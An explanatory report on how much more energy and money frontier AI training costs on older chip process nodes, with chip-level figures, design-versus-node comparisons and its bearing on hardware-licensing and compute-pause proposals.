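# The cost and energy penalty of training frontier AI models on older chip processes

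## Process nodes, training runs and the licensing question

The older-node penalty is the extra energy or money needed to train an AI model on chips from an older manufacturing process, expressed as a multiple. With an energy penalty of 3, a training computation uses three times the electricity it would use on the newest AI chips. The size of the penalty matters for export controls, which keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and for proposals under which AI chips would stop working unless somebody kept renewing their permission to run. Anyone who wanted to train a large model outside such a scheme would probably have to use older-node chips and incur the penalty.

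### Process nodes

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Its name (14nm, 7nm, 3nm) was once a length, but the number is now a label for the generation and does not give the size of every feature, as Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* points out. A smaller number means a newer generation, which generally fits more transistors, the switches that do the computing, into each square millimetre.

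Process node labels can be very misleading. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor made on a 7nm-class production line in China. Its tightest wires are 32.5nm apart, centre to centre. The distance is 36nm in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which Intel makes on a process it calls 18A, for 18 ångströms or 1.8nm. The "7nm" chip therefore has finer wiring than the "1.8nm" chip, and the spacing in both is several times the number on the label.

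Ahmad and Wagner themselves call that comparison true but cherry-picked. Transistor density is a fairer measure. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, gives about 113 million transistors per square millimetre for the Chinese process and 224 million for N3P, the 3nm-class process used for Nvidia's newest accelerator. But density is a poor guide to speed or power use. According to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A* (2026), the Chinese process is slightly denser than N6, a Taiwanese process of similar class, yet the Kirin 9030 performs like a flagship phone chip from about three years ago and is much less energy-efficient than its current rivals.

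### Who makes chips at which node

Most companies that design AI chips do not make them. They send their designs to a foundry, a firm that manufactures chips for others. For the most advanced chips, that foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD among TSMC's customers.

TSMC makes chips on many process nodes at once. In the third quarter of 2026, 2nm chips brought in 8% of its revenue, 3nm chips 33%, 5nm chips 28% and 7nm chips 10%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. AI accelerators, the chips that do the parallel arithmetic of training, are a step behind the newest node. Nvidia's Rubin is a 3nm-class chip and its predecessor, Blackwell, is a 4nm-class one (TSMC counts 4nm within its 5nm family). The leading edge for AI chips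 in 2026 is therefore the 4nm and 3nm classes.

China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes its most advanced mass-produced chips on N+3, the third generation of its 7nm technology. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and placed it close to, but short of, a true 5nm equivalent. Huawei also uses N+3 for the computing dies of the Ascend 950, its flagship accelerator of 2026.

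SMIC is held back by lithography, the step in which a machine uses light to project the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns call for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only ASML, a Dutch company, builds EUV machines, and export controls by the United States and its allies keep them from Chinese buyers. SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193nm.

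A single DUV exposure cannot print wires 32.5nm apart, so SMIC builds its densest layers in stages. For the tightest layers, it uses self-aligned quadruple patterning. The foundry prints a coarse set of lines, coats their sides with a thin film, and removes the original lines, leaving the coatings as twice as many finer lines. Repeating the process produces four lines for each one printed. Each added stage takes machine time and can introduce defects that reduce the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. SMIC can push DUV further, but Epoch AI expects its chips to get no denser than a 5nm equivalent before the end of the decade, with TSMC's remaining about twice as dense throughout.

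### Counting the work of a training run

Training a model means repeatedly running text or other data through it, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting its parameters slightly to reduce that error. This work is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), so a model with 500 billion parameters trained on 33 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 FLOP.

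A chip's rate depends on its number format, meaning how many bits it uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. As a rough rule, according to Epoch AI, halving the bits doubles the rate, so comparing chips across formats can produce a false gap. Nvidia's B300 has a peak of 13.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s in FP4, and Huawei's Ascend 950 reaches 2 × 10^15 in the same format, a ratio of 6.75. In FP8 the Ascend's peak is 1 × 10^15. Comparing the B300's FP4 figure with the Ascend's FP8 figure would give a ratio of 13.5, twice the like-for-like ratio.

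Training runs also fall short of the chips' peak rate, because the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. The share of the peak that a run achieves is called utilisation. Waiting tends to grow with the number of chips that have to exchange results. It also depends on software, and Epoch AI regards Huawei's software as far less mature than Nvidia's.

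Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (first shipped in 2022) with the same peak rate on paper. An Ascend 950DT, the training-capable version with faster memory, has about half the FP8 rate of an H100, so it counts as roughly half an H100-equivalent. The unit is useful for comparing stocks of chips, but Epoch AI cautions that it leaves out memory, networking and software. It also leaves out electricity, so two clusters of 50,000 H100-equivalents can have very different power bills.

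### Chips, time and energy

With these quantities, two formulas cover most of what a training run needs. The number of chips is

number of chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

and the energy is

energy = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per joule × utilisation) × site overhead

Peak FLOP per joule is a chip's peak rate divided by its power draw in watts, since a watt is a joule per second. Site overhead is a multiplier that accounts for all other power use, such as host processors, network switches, cooling and power conversion losses. The multiplier must match what the power figure covers. A figure for the bare chip needs a larger overhead than one for a whole rack, which already includes the processors and switches inside it.

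Spreading a training run over more time reduces the number of chips needed but not the energy used. Energy is the number of chips times watts per chip times seconds, and doubling the seconds halves the number of chips. This holds if the chips run at the same speed and utilisation. Running them more slowly at a lower voltage would save some energy, and a smaller cluster may waste less time on communication.

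A hypothetical training run takes 10^26 FLOP in BF16 at 40% utilisation, and the site uses 1.5 times as much power as the chips alone. Chip A has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and draws 1,000 watts, about what Epoch AI gives for a current AI chip at full load. Chip B draws the same power but has half the peak FLOP/s.

| Chip | Length of run | Chips needed | Site energy | Average site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
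| A | 100 days | 29,000 | 104 GWh | 43 MW |
| A | 200 days | 14,500 | 104 GWh | 22 MW |
| B | 100 days | 58,000 | 208 GWh | 87 MW |
| B | 200 days | 29,000 | 208 GWh | 43 MW |

A developer who trains on chip B for twice as long as on chip A needs the same number of chips and the same grid connection. The run still uses twice as much energy, so the electricity bill is still double.

In a comparison of two kinds of hardware the total FLOP drops out, and the energy penalty is a product of ratios:

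energy penalty = (leading-edge ÷ older FLOP per joule) × (leading-edge ÷ older utilisation) × (older ÷ leading-edge site overhead)

Because the terms multiply, modest losses compound quickly. If the older chip does a third of the work per joule and the run achieves 30% utilisation on it instead of 40%, training takes four times as much energy, before counting any difference in cooling or networking.

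### The licensing proposal

In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, published "d/acc: one year later" (Buterin, 2025), which ChainCatcher published in translation as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*. By "d/acc" he means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers and that do not concentrate power. In the post, he considers what to do if dangerous AI is only a few years away. He prefers legal liability for harm, but if he became convinced that something stronger was needed, he would choose a "soft pause" button on industrial-scale hardware.

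The button would rely on a trusted chip that makers fit to industrial-scale AI hardware. The hardware would keep running only if it received three signatures every week, one from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The bodies would normally sign without anyone noticing, but would stop in an emergency. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin as saying the aim is to be able to "reduce worldwide available compute by ~90-99% for 1-2 years", which would give people time to prepare.

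The same signatures would work for every device, so the signing bodies could not keep one country's data centres running while shutting down another's. Buterin thinks this would make it hard to exempt armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. The scheme excludes consumer hardware, since its target of a 90–99% cut can be met without controlling every laptop. He concedes that it is a stopgap, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders' Call*, he was still arguing for it in December 2025, this time as an alternative to a moratorium on data centres.

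Other designs would license chips one at a time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a cryptographic key that unlocks a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) sketches a version that a manufacturer could deliver, perhaps within a year, as a firmware update to existing chips that have certain common security features. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global "Compute Pause Button" that combines technical controls with hardware tracing and regulation. All of these are hardware-licensing regimes, in which AI chips run only while they hold a valid, regularly renewed authorisation.

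Each of them depends on the manufacturer to build in the lock or issue the firmware that contains it. A chip from a factory outside the agreement has no lock, so it keeps running when the signatures stop.

Buterin has a partial answer to this. In a reply to a critic, which Coinlive relayed in translation, he argued that defectors could not just secretly flip a few switches, because they would have to manufacture new hardware, which takes months of preparation. This is a fair point about a government that decides to cheat after the pause begins, but it is much weaker for one whose foundries already make unlicensed accelerators.

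Such foundries would mostly be working at older nodes. Leading-edge production depends on TSMC and ASML, and the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in most accelerators comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. An agreement binding these five firms would cover nearly all new leading-edge chips. A foundry outside the agreement would be in roughly the same position as SMIC, which lacks EUV. Volumes there are small so far, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to be less than 4% of Nvidia's in H100-equivalents. Leading-edge chips that were already privately held or smuggled when the rule took effect might also escape it, but that stock would age and nobody could replenish it.

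CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warned in *AI Chips: What They Are and Why They Matter* (2020) that older AI chips bring overall costs and slowdowns at least ten times those of state-of-the-art ones. The leading edge has moved since then, and one figure can hardly fit both 7nm and 28nm. A government-backed developer might easily absorb a twofold penalty, while a thirtyfold penalty could put a frontier training run out of reach. The outsider can also compensate by buying more chips and electricity, training for longer, or finding algorithms that need fewer FLOP. We therefore need to know how large the penalty is for a whole training run at 7nm, 14nm and older nodes, and whether an actor with enough money, electricity and time could make up the difference.

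## How much of the efficiency gain comes from the process node

Going by peak FP16 rates and rated power, Nvidia's H100 (2022) does about 20 times as much work per joule as its P100 (2016). Smaller transistors account for only part of that gain. Nvidia also redesigned the chip three times over those years, and a designer limited to an older node can copy many of the changes. The older-node penalty therefore depends on how much of the gain came from manufacturing rather than design.

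### Switching energy and Dennard scaling

Each time a transistor switches, the circuit charges or discharges a small capacitance in the transistor and the wires attached to it, and the energy ends up as heat. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, use the standard formula:

energy per switch = ½ × capacitance × voltage²

Switching energy depends on the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage saves a lot of energy, but it also makes the transistor slower. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Dally, described a small test chip that the company designed for TSMC's 5nm process. The chip runs at 0.46 to 1.05 volts. By the formula, a switch at the lowest voltage takes about a fifth of the energy it takes at the highest. But the clock slows from 1,760 to 152 MHz, so matching the output of one chip at the highest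 voltage would take nearly twelve at the lowest.

In 1974, Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to shrink transistors without raising the heat from each square millimetre, a pattern now known as Dennard scaling. If every dimension and the voltage shrink to 0.7 of their former values, the capacitance does too, and the energy per switch falls to 0.7 × 0.7², or about a third. Twice as many transistors fit into the same area, and each can switch about 1.4 times as fast. A chip of the same size can therefore do nearly three times as much work (2 × 1.4) with about a third of the energy per switch, so it uses about the same power as before.

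This stopped working in the mid-2000s because of leakage. A transistor lets a little current through even when it is off. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it has to turn on at a lower voltage too, and the leakage grows exponentially as that threshold falls. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked 10 billionths of an ampere at 0.65 volts, the chip would lose 520 of its rated 700 watts while doing nothing. Designers keep actual leakage well below that, partly by not lowering the voltage further. One 2014 study that Ho and colleagues cite put it at under 2% of a processor's energy.

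Supply voltages fell from 5 volts to about 1 volt in the 1990s and early 2000s, which alone cut switching energy 25-fold. Going from 1 volt to the 0.65 volts that Ho and colleagues assume for a modern processor cuts it only by a further factor of 2.4. If the voltage does not fall, shrinking a transistor to 0.7 of its size cuts its switching energy only to 0.7 of its previous level. Fitting twice as many transistors into the same area and running them 1.4 times as fast then doubles the heat from each square millimetre.

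*Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019) covers 4,031 processors released since 2000, nearly half of them GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips from which Nvidia's accelerators descend). Power per transistor kept falling with each node, and power per square millimetre stayed between 1.2 and 1.8 watts for most nodes. The first 7nm GPUs, however, had a higher power density than 98% of the chips at other nodes. There were only eight of them at the time, so this was only an early sign of a change in the trend.

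New transistor shapes have restored some of the lost savings. At 16nm, TSMC replaced flat transistors with FinFETs, in which the channel that carries the current stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it. This lets the gate shut off the current more completely. According to TSMC's *Transistor Structure*, the change allowed a significant cut in supply voltage, which helps explain why the step from 28nm to 16nm saved so much energy.

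### The foundries' figures for each step

Foundries advertise each new node by comparing it with an earlier one. The table gives TSMC's figures, with a range where its published claims differ.

| Step | Power at the same speed | Or speed at the same power | Logic density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28nm to 16nm | 55–70% lower | 35–65% higher | 2× |
| 16nm to 7nm | 55–65% lower | 30–35% higher | 3× |
| 7nm to 5nm | 30% lower | 15% higher | 1.84× |
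| 5nm to 3nm | 25–35% lower | 10–18% higher | 1.6–1.7× |

For 16nm, the smaller gains come from a TSMC conference paper, *A 16nm FinFET CMOS technology for mobile SoC and computing applications* (2013). The larger ones are for an improved version of the process and come from a description reproduced in StatNano's *16FF+ (FinFET Plus)* (2016). For 7nm, TSMC's *Optimized for Mobile and AI* gives a power saving of 55%, while TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer* gives 65%. Cadence, which makes chip-design software, traces the 65% to a test design using the ARM Cortex-A72, a processor core for phones. The 5nm figures are in WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm*. For 3nm, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Kicks Off 3nm Production* gives a saving of 25–30% for the first version of the process and 34% for the second. TSMC claimed 30–35% when it began volume production.

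Each of these steps can provide a power saving or a speed gain, but not both in full. A design that moves from 7nm to 5nm can run at its old speed on 30% less power, 15% faster on the same power, or somewhere in between. Each operation takes 30% less energy at the old speed, but only 13% less at the higher speed, because the chip does 15% more work with the same power.

Multiplying the node-to-node gains gives each node's penalty relative to 3nm. The results are rough because each stated gain comes from a different test design and some are "up to" figures.

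| Node | Energy per operation, gains taken as lower power | Energy per operation, gains taken as speed | Area for the same logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3nm | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5nm | 1.3–1.5 | 1.1–1.2 | 1.6–1.7 |
| 7nm | 1.9–2.2 | 1.3–1.4 | 2.9–3.1 |
| 16nm | 4.2–6.3 | 1.6–1.8 | 8.8–9.4 |
| 28nm | 9.4–21 | 2.2–3.0 | 18–19 |

The second column is the better guide to training. Training splits easily into parallel work, so a designer can use a power saving to run more arithmetic units at the same speed instead of running a few of them faster. By that measure, a 7nm transistor uses about twice as much energy as a 3nm one, and a 28nm transistor uses at least nine times as much. Most of the penalty at 28nm comes from the two older steps. TSMC counts its 12nm process as part of the 16nm family, so it belongs with 16nm in this table.

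The density column overstates how much a whole chip shrinks at newer nodes, because it covers only logic, the transistors that compute. Accelerators also hold a lot of SRAM, the fast on-chip memory that stores data near the logic, and SRAM has shrunk less. SemiWiki reports that the move from 7nm to 5nm made SRAM only 1.35 times as dense, against 1.84 times for logic. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution*, the SRAM cell is 5% smaller than at 5nm in the first version of the 3nm process and no smaller in the second. WikiChip Fuse reports that TSMC projected a typical phone chip would be 35–40% smaller at 5nm than at 7nm, whereas the logic figure alone would imply 46%.

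TSMC's 7nm process is also only a stand-in for SMIC's. SMIC's N+3 is denser than TSMC's original 7nm process, so TSMC's N3P is only about twice as dense as N+3 by Epoch AI's figures, compared with the threefold gap in the table. But higher density does not guarantee a matching power saving, and the Kirin 9030's poor energy efficiency suggests that SMIC has not achieved one.

### Moving data costs more than arithmetic

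An accelerator spends much of its energy moving data, and the foundries' transistor figures mostly leave out that energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a modern chip uses about 0.15 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for an FP16 operation, about 0.6 to send one bit across the chip, and about 5 to read one bit from external memory. An FP16 number has 16 bits, so sending it across the chip uses about 60 times as much energy as the operation, and reading it from external memory uses more than 500 times as much.

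Chips avoid most of this by fetching a number once and reusing it from a small memory next to the arithmetic units. Reading from more distant memory takes much more energy. In Dally's figures, which are for an older process, multiplying two 32-bit numbers takes 3.7 picojoules, while reading one takes 5 picojoules from a memory of a few kilobytes beside the arithmetic units, 50 from a memory of several megabytes elsewhere on the chip, and 640 from external memory.

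A newer node does little to reduce the energy used to move data over longer distances. The energy needed to send a bit along a wire depends on the wire's capacitance, and Ho and colleagues give about 2 picofarads per centimetre, a figure that has hardly changed in one or two decades. At 0.7 volts, the switching formula gives 0.5 picojoules for a one-centimetre wire, close to their estimate for crossing a chip. Wires inside an arithmetic unit get shorter when the unit shrinks, but designers of large accelerators use the freed space for more units and keep the die at around 800 square millimetres, so the distance across the chip stays the same. External memory is on separate chips with their own manufacturing process, so its energy use does not depend on the processor's node.

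The energy penalty for a whole accelerator should be smaller than the penalty for its transistors alone, provided that the older-node chip has equally good memory and reuses data equally well. If half of a 3nm chip's energy went to transistors that need twice as much at 7nm, and half to data movement that needs the same at both nodes, the 7nm chip would use 1.5 times as much energy overall, rather than twice as much.

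### Matrix units, number formats and sparsity

Before a processor can multiply two numbers, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules on a 45nm process. A single FP16 multiply-and-add takes 1.5 picojoules, so a chip that handles them one at a time uses twenty times as much energy on the overhead as on the arithmetic. Ordinary processors have even more overhead. In one of Dally's examples, an ARM core uses 250 picojoules on an instruction to add two 16-bit integers, while the addition itself takes 0.032 picojoules.

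Matrix-multiply units remove most of that waste. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which are long, regular lists of multiply-and-add operations. Nvidia's Tensor Cores perform a block of these operations with one instruction. The arithmetic for the block uses 110 picojoules and the overhead is still 30 picojoules, so the overhead falls from twenty times the arithmetic energy to about a quarter of it. This saving comes from the circuit design, so it is as available at 28nm as at 3nm.

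Smaller number formats also save energy at any node. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. In Dally's table, multiplying two 32-bit integers takes 3.1 picojoules, and multiplying two 8-bit integers takes 0.2. The 8-bit numbers also need only a quarter of the memory traffic. Keeping training accurate with so few bits is difficult, but this is a problem of algorithms and software more than of manufacturing.

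Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can double their peak rate if two of every four numbers in a matrix are zero. Most training uses dense matrices, in which few numbers are exactly zero, so it doesn't benefit. Peak rates that include sparsity are therefore twice as high as the rates relevant to training.

Nvidia's K20X performed about 4 trillion operations per second in 2012, and the H100 reached 4,000 trillion a decade later. In a 2023 talk, Dally split this thousandfold gain into four factors and estimated how much each contributed. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) updates the estimates to include the B200, which reaches 20,000 trillion.

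| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller number formats | 16× | 32× |
| Complex instructions, such as matrix multiplication | 12.5× | 12.5× |
| Process node (28nm to 5nm, then to 4nm) | 2.5× | 3× |
| Sparsity | 2× | 2× |
| More silicon per chip | – | 2× |
| Total | 1,000× | about 5,000× |

The process node supplied 1.3 of the ten doublings that make up the thousandfold gain. That is a surprisingly small share for a move from 28 nanometres to five, but the table measures peak speed on inference (running a trained model), and it compares FP32 on the oldest chip with FP8 or FP4 on the newest. Number format is the largest factor in the table, and it contributes nothing when two chips use the same format. Energy efficiency also rose less than speed. Dally puts the efficiency gain at 1,250-fold up to the B200, which implies that each chip's power draw roughly quadrupled.

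Dally's 2.5 also looks low beside TSMC's figures, which multiply to a power saving of between 7 and 14 times from 28nm to 5nm. TSMC's speed gains multiply to between 2.0 and 2.6. Dally does not show how he got his number, but it is consistent with a company using much of each node's benefit to make its chips faster. Sun and colleagues found that GPU clock rates tripled from about 600 MHz to 1.8 GHz, with the biggest jump around 2016, when Nvidia released its first 16nm generation.

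Dally's breakdown probably understates the contribution of manufacturing. Logic became about 11 times as dense between 28nm and 5nm, and without the extra transistors Nvidia could not have fitted nearly as many matrix units on one chip. Dally also works for Nvidia, which sells chip designs and buys its manufacturing from another company, so he may be inclined to credit design. Even so, his breakdown gives good reason not to attribute the whole difference between an old accelerator and a new one to the process node.

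### What happened when the node stayed the same

Nvidia's products allow a rough test, because the company has twice released a new generation of chips on nearly the same process as the last. Most of the efficiency gain in those cases must have come from design. The figures below are for single accelerators, including in-package memory, and use peak rates and Nvidia's rated power.

| Generations | Process | Number format | Peak, trillion FLOP/s | Rated watts | Gain in FLOP per joule |
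|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | 16nm to 12nm (same family) | FP16 | 21 to 125 | 300 to 300 | 5.9× |
| V100 to A100 | 12nm to 7nm | FP16 | 125 to 312 | 300 to 400 | 1.9× |
| A100 to H100 | 7nm to 4nm class | FP16 | 312 to 989 | 400 to 700 | 1.8× |
| H100 to B200 | 4nm class to 4nm class | FP8, with sparsity | 4,000 to 10,000 | 700 to 1,000–1,200 | 1.5–1.75× |

The biggest improvement by far was from the P100 to the V100, which were made on nearly the same node. Most of it came from Tensor Cores, which the V100 was the first chip to include. They speed up only matrix multiplication, but that is most of the computation in training a language model.

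When Nvidia moved from 12nm to 7nm, peak FLOP per joule rose by a factor of 1.9, less than the factor of at least 2.2 that TSMC's stated power saving would give without any improvement in design. From 7nm to the 4nm class, it rose by a factor of 1.8, more than the factor of about 1.4 that TSMC claims for 5nm. Because these differences run in opposite directions, comparing a single pair of chips is not enough to isolate the effect of a node.

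Rated power is a limit, and actual consumption can differ. Nvidia also sells the A100 as a 250-watt card with the same peak rate, and by that rating its efficiency gain over the V100 would be 3.0 times instead of 1.9. The A100's advantage is smaller on real workloads. *Defying Moore*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, timed both chips on six standard AI tasks. The A100 was 2.1 times as fast as the V100 at training BERT, an early language model, but only 1.2 times as fast on a recommendation system. That system was limited mainly by latency, short delays that extra arithmetic units and memory bandwidth do little to reduce. If both chips drew their full rated power (300 watts for the V100 and 400 for the A100), the A100 would do about 1.6 times as much work per joule on BERT.

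The B200 gets much of its extra speed from a second die. Its two large dies deliver 2.5 times the H100's FP8 rate, or 1.25 times as much per die. Adding silicon makes a chip faster but also raises its power draw, so it doesn't by itself reduce the energy used per operation. The same limit applies to Huawei, whose roadmap has performance quadrupling between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970 in 2028. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of the performance increase would have to come from larger dies or more of them.

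Adding matrix units was also a one-time gain. Nvidia gained a factor of six at 12nm because the P100 had none. A new 7nm accelerator and the 3nm accelerator it competes with will both have them from the start. The design advances behind most of Nvidia's past gains therefore mostly cancel out when both chips are modern.

### The case for specialised 12nm chips

*Defying Moore* makes the most detailed case that good design can replace a newer node. The researchers chose 12nm because later nodes do little to reduce the cost per transistor, and because US restrictions on China begin just below it. They first estimated what a better node contributes by itself, then designed a 12nm chip to compete with Nvidia's A100 and H100.

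Their estimate divides the running time of a task into a share limited by memory bandwidth, a share limited by arithmetic and a share limited by latency:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (bandwidth share ÷ bandwidth gain + arithmetic share ÷ arithmetic gain + latency share ÷ latency gain)

In one estimate, arithmetic accounts for 64% of a large language model's running time, memory bandwidth for 26% and latency for 10%. Moving from 12nm to 3nm makes the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast, because 6.7 times as many units fit on the die and each runs 2.165 times as fast. Memory bandwidth does not depend on the node, so its gain is 1. The latency gain is taken to be the square root of the density gain, or 2.6. With each share divided by its gain, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.044 + 0.26 + 0.038), or 2.9. From 7nm to 3nm, the speedup is only 1.45.

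Memory transfers take 26% of the time, so if they get no faster, the total speed-up cannot exceed 3.8, even with infinitely fast arithmetic. But designers rarely leave memory unchanged when they speed up the arithmetic. Dally's slides list a bandwidth of 3.4 terabytes per second for the H100 and 8 terabytes per second for the B200, which is made on nearly the same node. The estimate also overpredicted the A100's lead over the V100 on five of the six tasks the researchers timed, and matched it on the sixth.

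These figures are speed-ups, not energy savings. *Defying Moore* lists relative power as 1.00 for 12nm, 0.61 for 7nm and 0.43 for both 5nm and 3nm. By those numbers, a 12nm transistor needs 2.3 times the power of a 3nm one, and a 7nm transistor needs 1.4 times. Both penalties are well below those implied by TSMC's claims. They may be too low, because the table shows no saving from 5nm to 3nm, where TSMC claims at least 25%. The scaling equations behind the table date from 2017 and only cover nodes down to 7nm.

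The researchers' chip, Galileo, is a grid of small tiles, each with a simple processor core, a unit that applies one operation to many numbers at once, and a share of the on-chip memory. Galileo omits the large register files of a GPU and the high-precision arithmetic that scientific computing needs but AI does not. Small programmable cores send each tile the data it will use without waiting for a request, which cuts traffic on the chip. The researchers sized one version, G7, to match the A100 and a larger one, G5, to compete with the H100.

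| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 12nm | 7nm | 12nm | 5nm class |
| Die area, mm² | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Peak FP16, trillion FLOP/s | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Rated watts | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Memory, GB | 16 | 40 | 32 | 80 |
| Average training speed | 2.2× the A100 | – | 1.1× the H100 | – |

On these numbers, a 12nm chip is well ahead of a 7nm one and slightly ahead of a 5nm-class one. Its reported power efficiency is also 6 times that of the A100 in training and 3 times that of the H100.

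Galileo, however, exists only as a simulation. The researchers recorded the operations in each AI task, then used a model of the chip to calculate how long Galileo would take to perform them. They estimated power and area with other models and scaled the results to 12nm. For Nvidia, they used published benchmark results and some of their own measurements. A simulated chip has no manufacturing defects or immature drivers, and the researchers describe software as a significant hurdle for any new architecture.

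G5 and the H100 have the same rated power, so G5, which trains 1.1 times as fast, should be about 1.1 times as efficient. The claimed factor of 3 comes from estimates of the energy per operation, 0.53 picojoules for G5 and 1.9 for the H100. Galileo's advantage may be real, since GPUs use a lot of energy moving data, but the G5 estimate is a model's output for a chip that nobody has built.

G5 also loses to the H100 at training BERT, the task closest to training a modern language model. The researchers attribute this to the H100's ability to switch calculations to FP8 automatically, and they point out that a 12nm chip could do the same. That is a reasonable defence, but the published version of G5 is still slower at this task.

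All the tests cover training on a single machine. The researchers argue that methods for spreading training over many machines don't depend on how fast each machine is, and they cite work in which perfect communication between chips improved performance by 10–40%. A frontier run requires thousands of chips to exchange results, and memory also becomes a problem. Dally estimated that one copy of GPT-4's parameters fills 20 GPUs. If each of those has 80 gigabytes, like the H100 in the table, the copy would need 50 G5 chips with 32 gigabytes each, and those chips would have to communicate more.

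### The same design on a newer node

Even if Galileo performed exactly as simulated, the comparison would be between a new design at 12nm and an established one at 5nm. TSMC's customers could build the new design at 3nm, and the researchers estimate it would then run up to 2.9 times as fast. Epoch AI makes the same point about Huawei, since Nvidia is improving its chips with the same methods Huawei uses and is also moving to denser process nodes.

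Companies using leading-edge nodes are already designing specialised chips too. Nvidia's 5nm test chip, which runs at 0.46 volts, performs 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt in a 4-bit format, compared with Dally's figure of 9 trillion for the H100 in 8-bit formats. The test chip is tiny and handles only inference, and some of its lead comes from the shorter numbers and the low voltage. Google and Amazon also have TSMC make AI chips to their own designs, and neither needs to serve the scientific customers for whom Nvidia keeps high-precision arithmetic.

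Copying takes time, though. *Defying Moore* puts the typical path from a detailed circuit design to a working chip at about 18 months. A developer outside a licensing regime who found a much better architecture could hold the lead for that long, or longer if the design stayed secret. But to match 3nm chips at 12nm, the design alone would need to cut energy use by a factor of 2.3 on the researchers' figures, and by a factor of between 4 and 6 on TSMC's.

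A developer on an older node may just as easily have the worse design. Nvidia's B300 has 6.75 times the FP4 rate of Huawei's Ascend 950, and manufacturing explains only part of that gap. The Nvidia chip has about twice the area of computing silicon. N+3 has about half the transistor density of a 3nm-class process, so the B300's 4nm-class process is less than twice as dense as N+3. Area and density together therefore explain a factor of about four at most, and the remaining factor of roughly 1.6 or more comes from clock speed, power limits and the design of the matrix units. Between 7nm and 3nm, the node alone increases energy use by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2, and a weaker chip design would add to that penalty.

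## Measured performance per watt of chips on older nodes

According to the foundries' figures, a 7nm transistor uses about twice as much energy as a 3nm one. Complete AI systems with 7nm-class chips have a larger energy penalty, even compared with the 4nm-class hardware that Nvidia sold before it moved to 3nm. The best-documented case is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, introduced in 2025, which needs about 2.3 times as much power as its Nvidia rival for the same peak BF16 throughput.

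### CloudMatrix 384 and GB200 NVL72

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* compares Huawei's CloudMatrix with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, drawing on work by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. A CloudMatrix links 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in one high-speed network and fills 16 racks, 12 for the accelerators and four for network switches. The GB200 NVL72 links 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. The article's power figures cover the whole system, including networking and storage.

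| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak BF16 per accelerator, trillion FLOP/s | 780 | 2,500 | 0.31 |
| Peak BF16 for the system, 10^15 FLOP/s | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| System power, kW | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| System power per accelerator, watts | 1,460 | 2,010 | 0.72 |
| Watts per trillion FLOP/s | 1.87 | 0.81 | 2.3 |

Each Ascend chip has less than a third of a Blackwell chip's peak rate, but its share of its system's power is almost three-quarters of a Blackwell chip's share. Huawei makes up for the slower chips by using more than five times as many.

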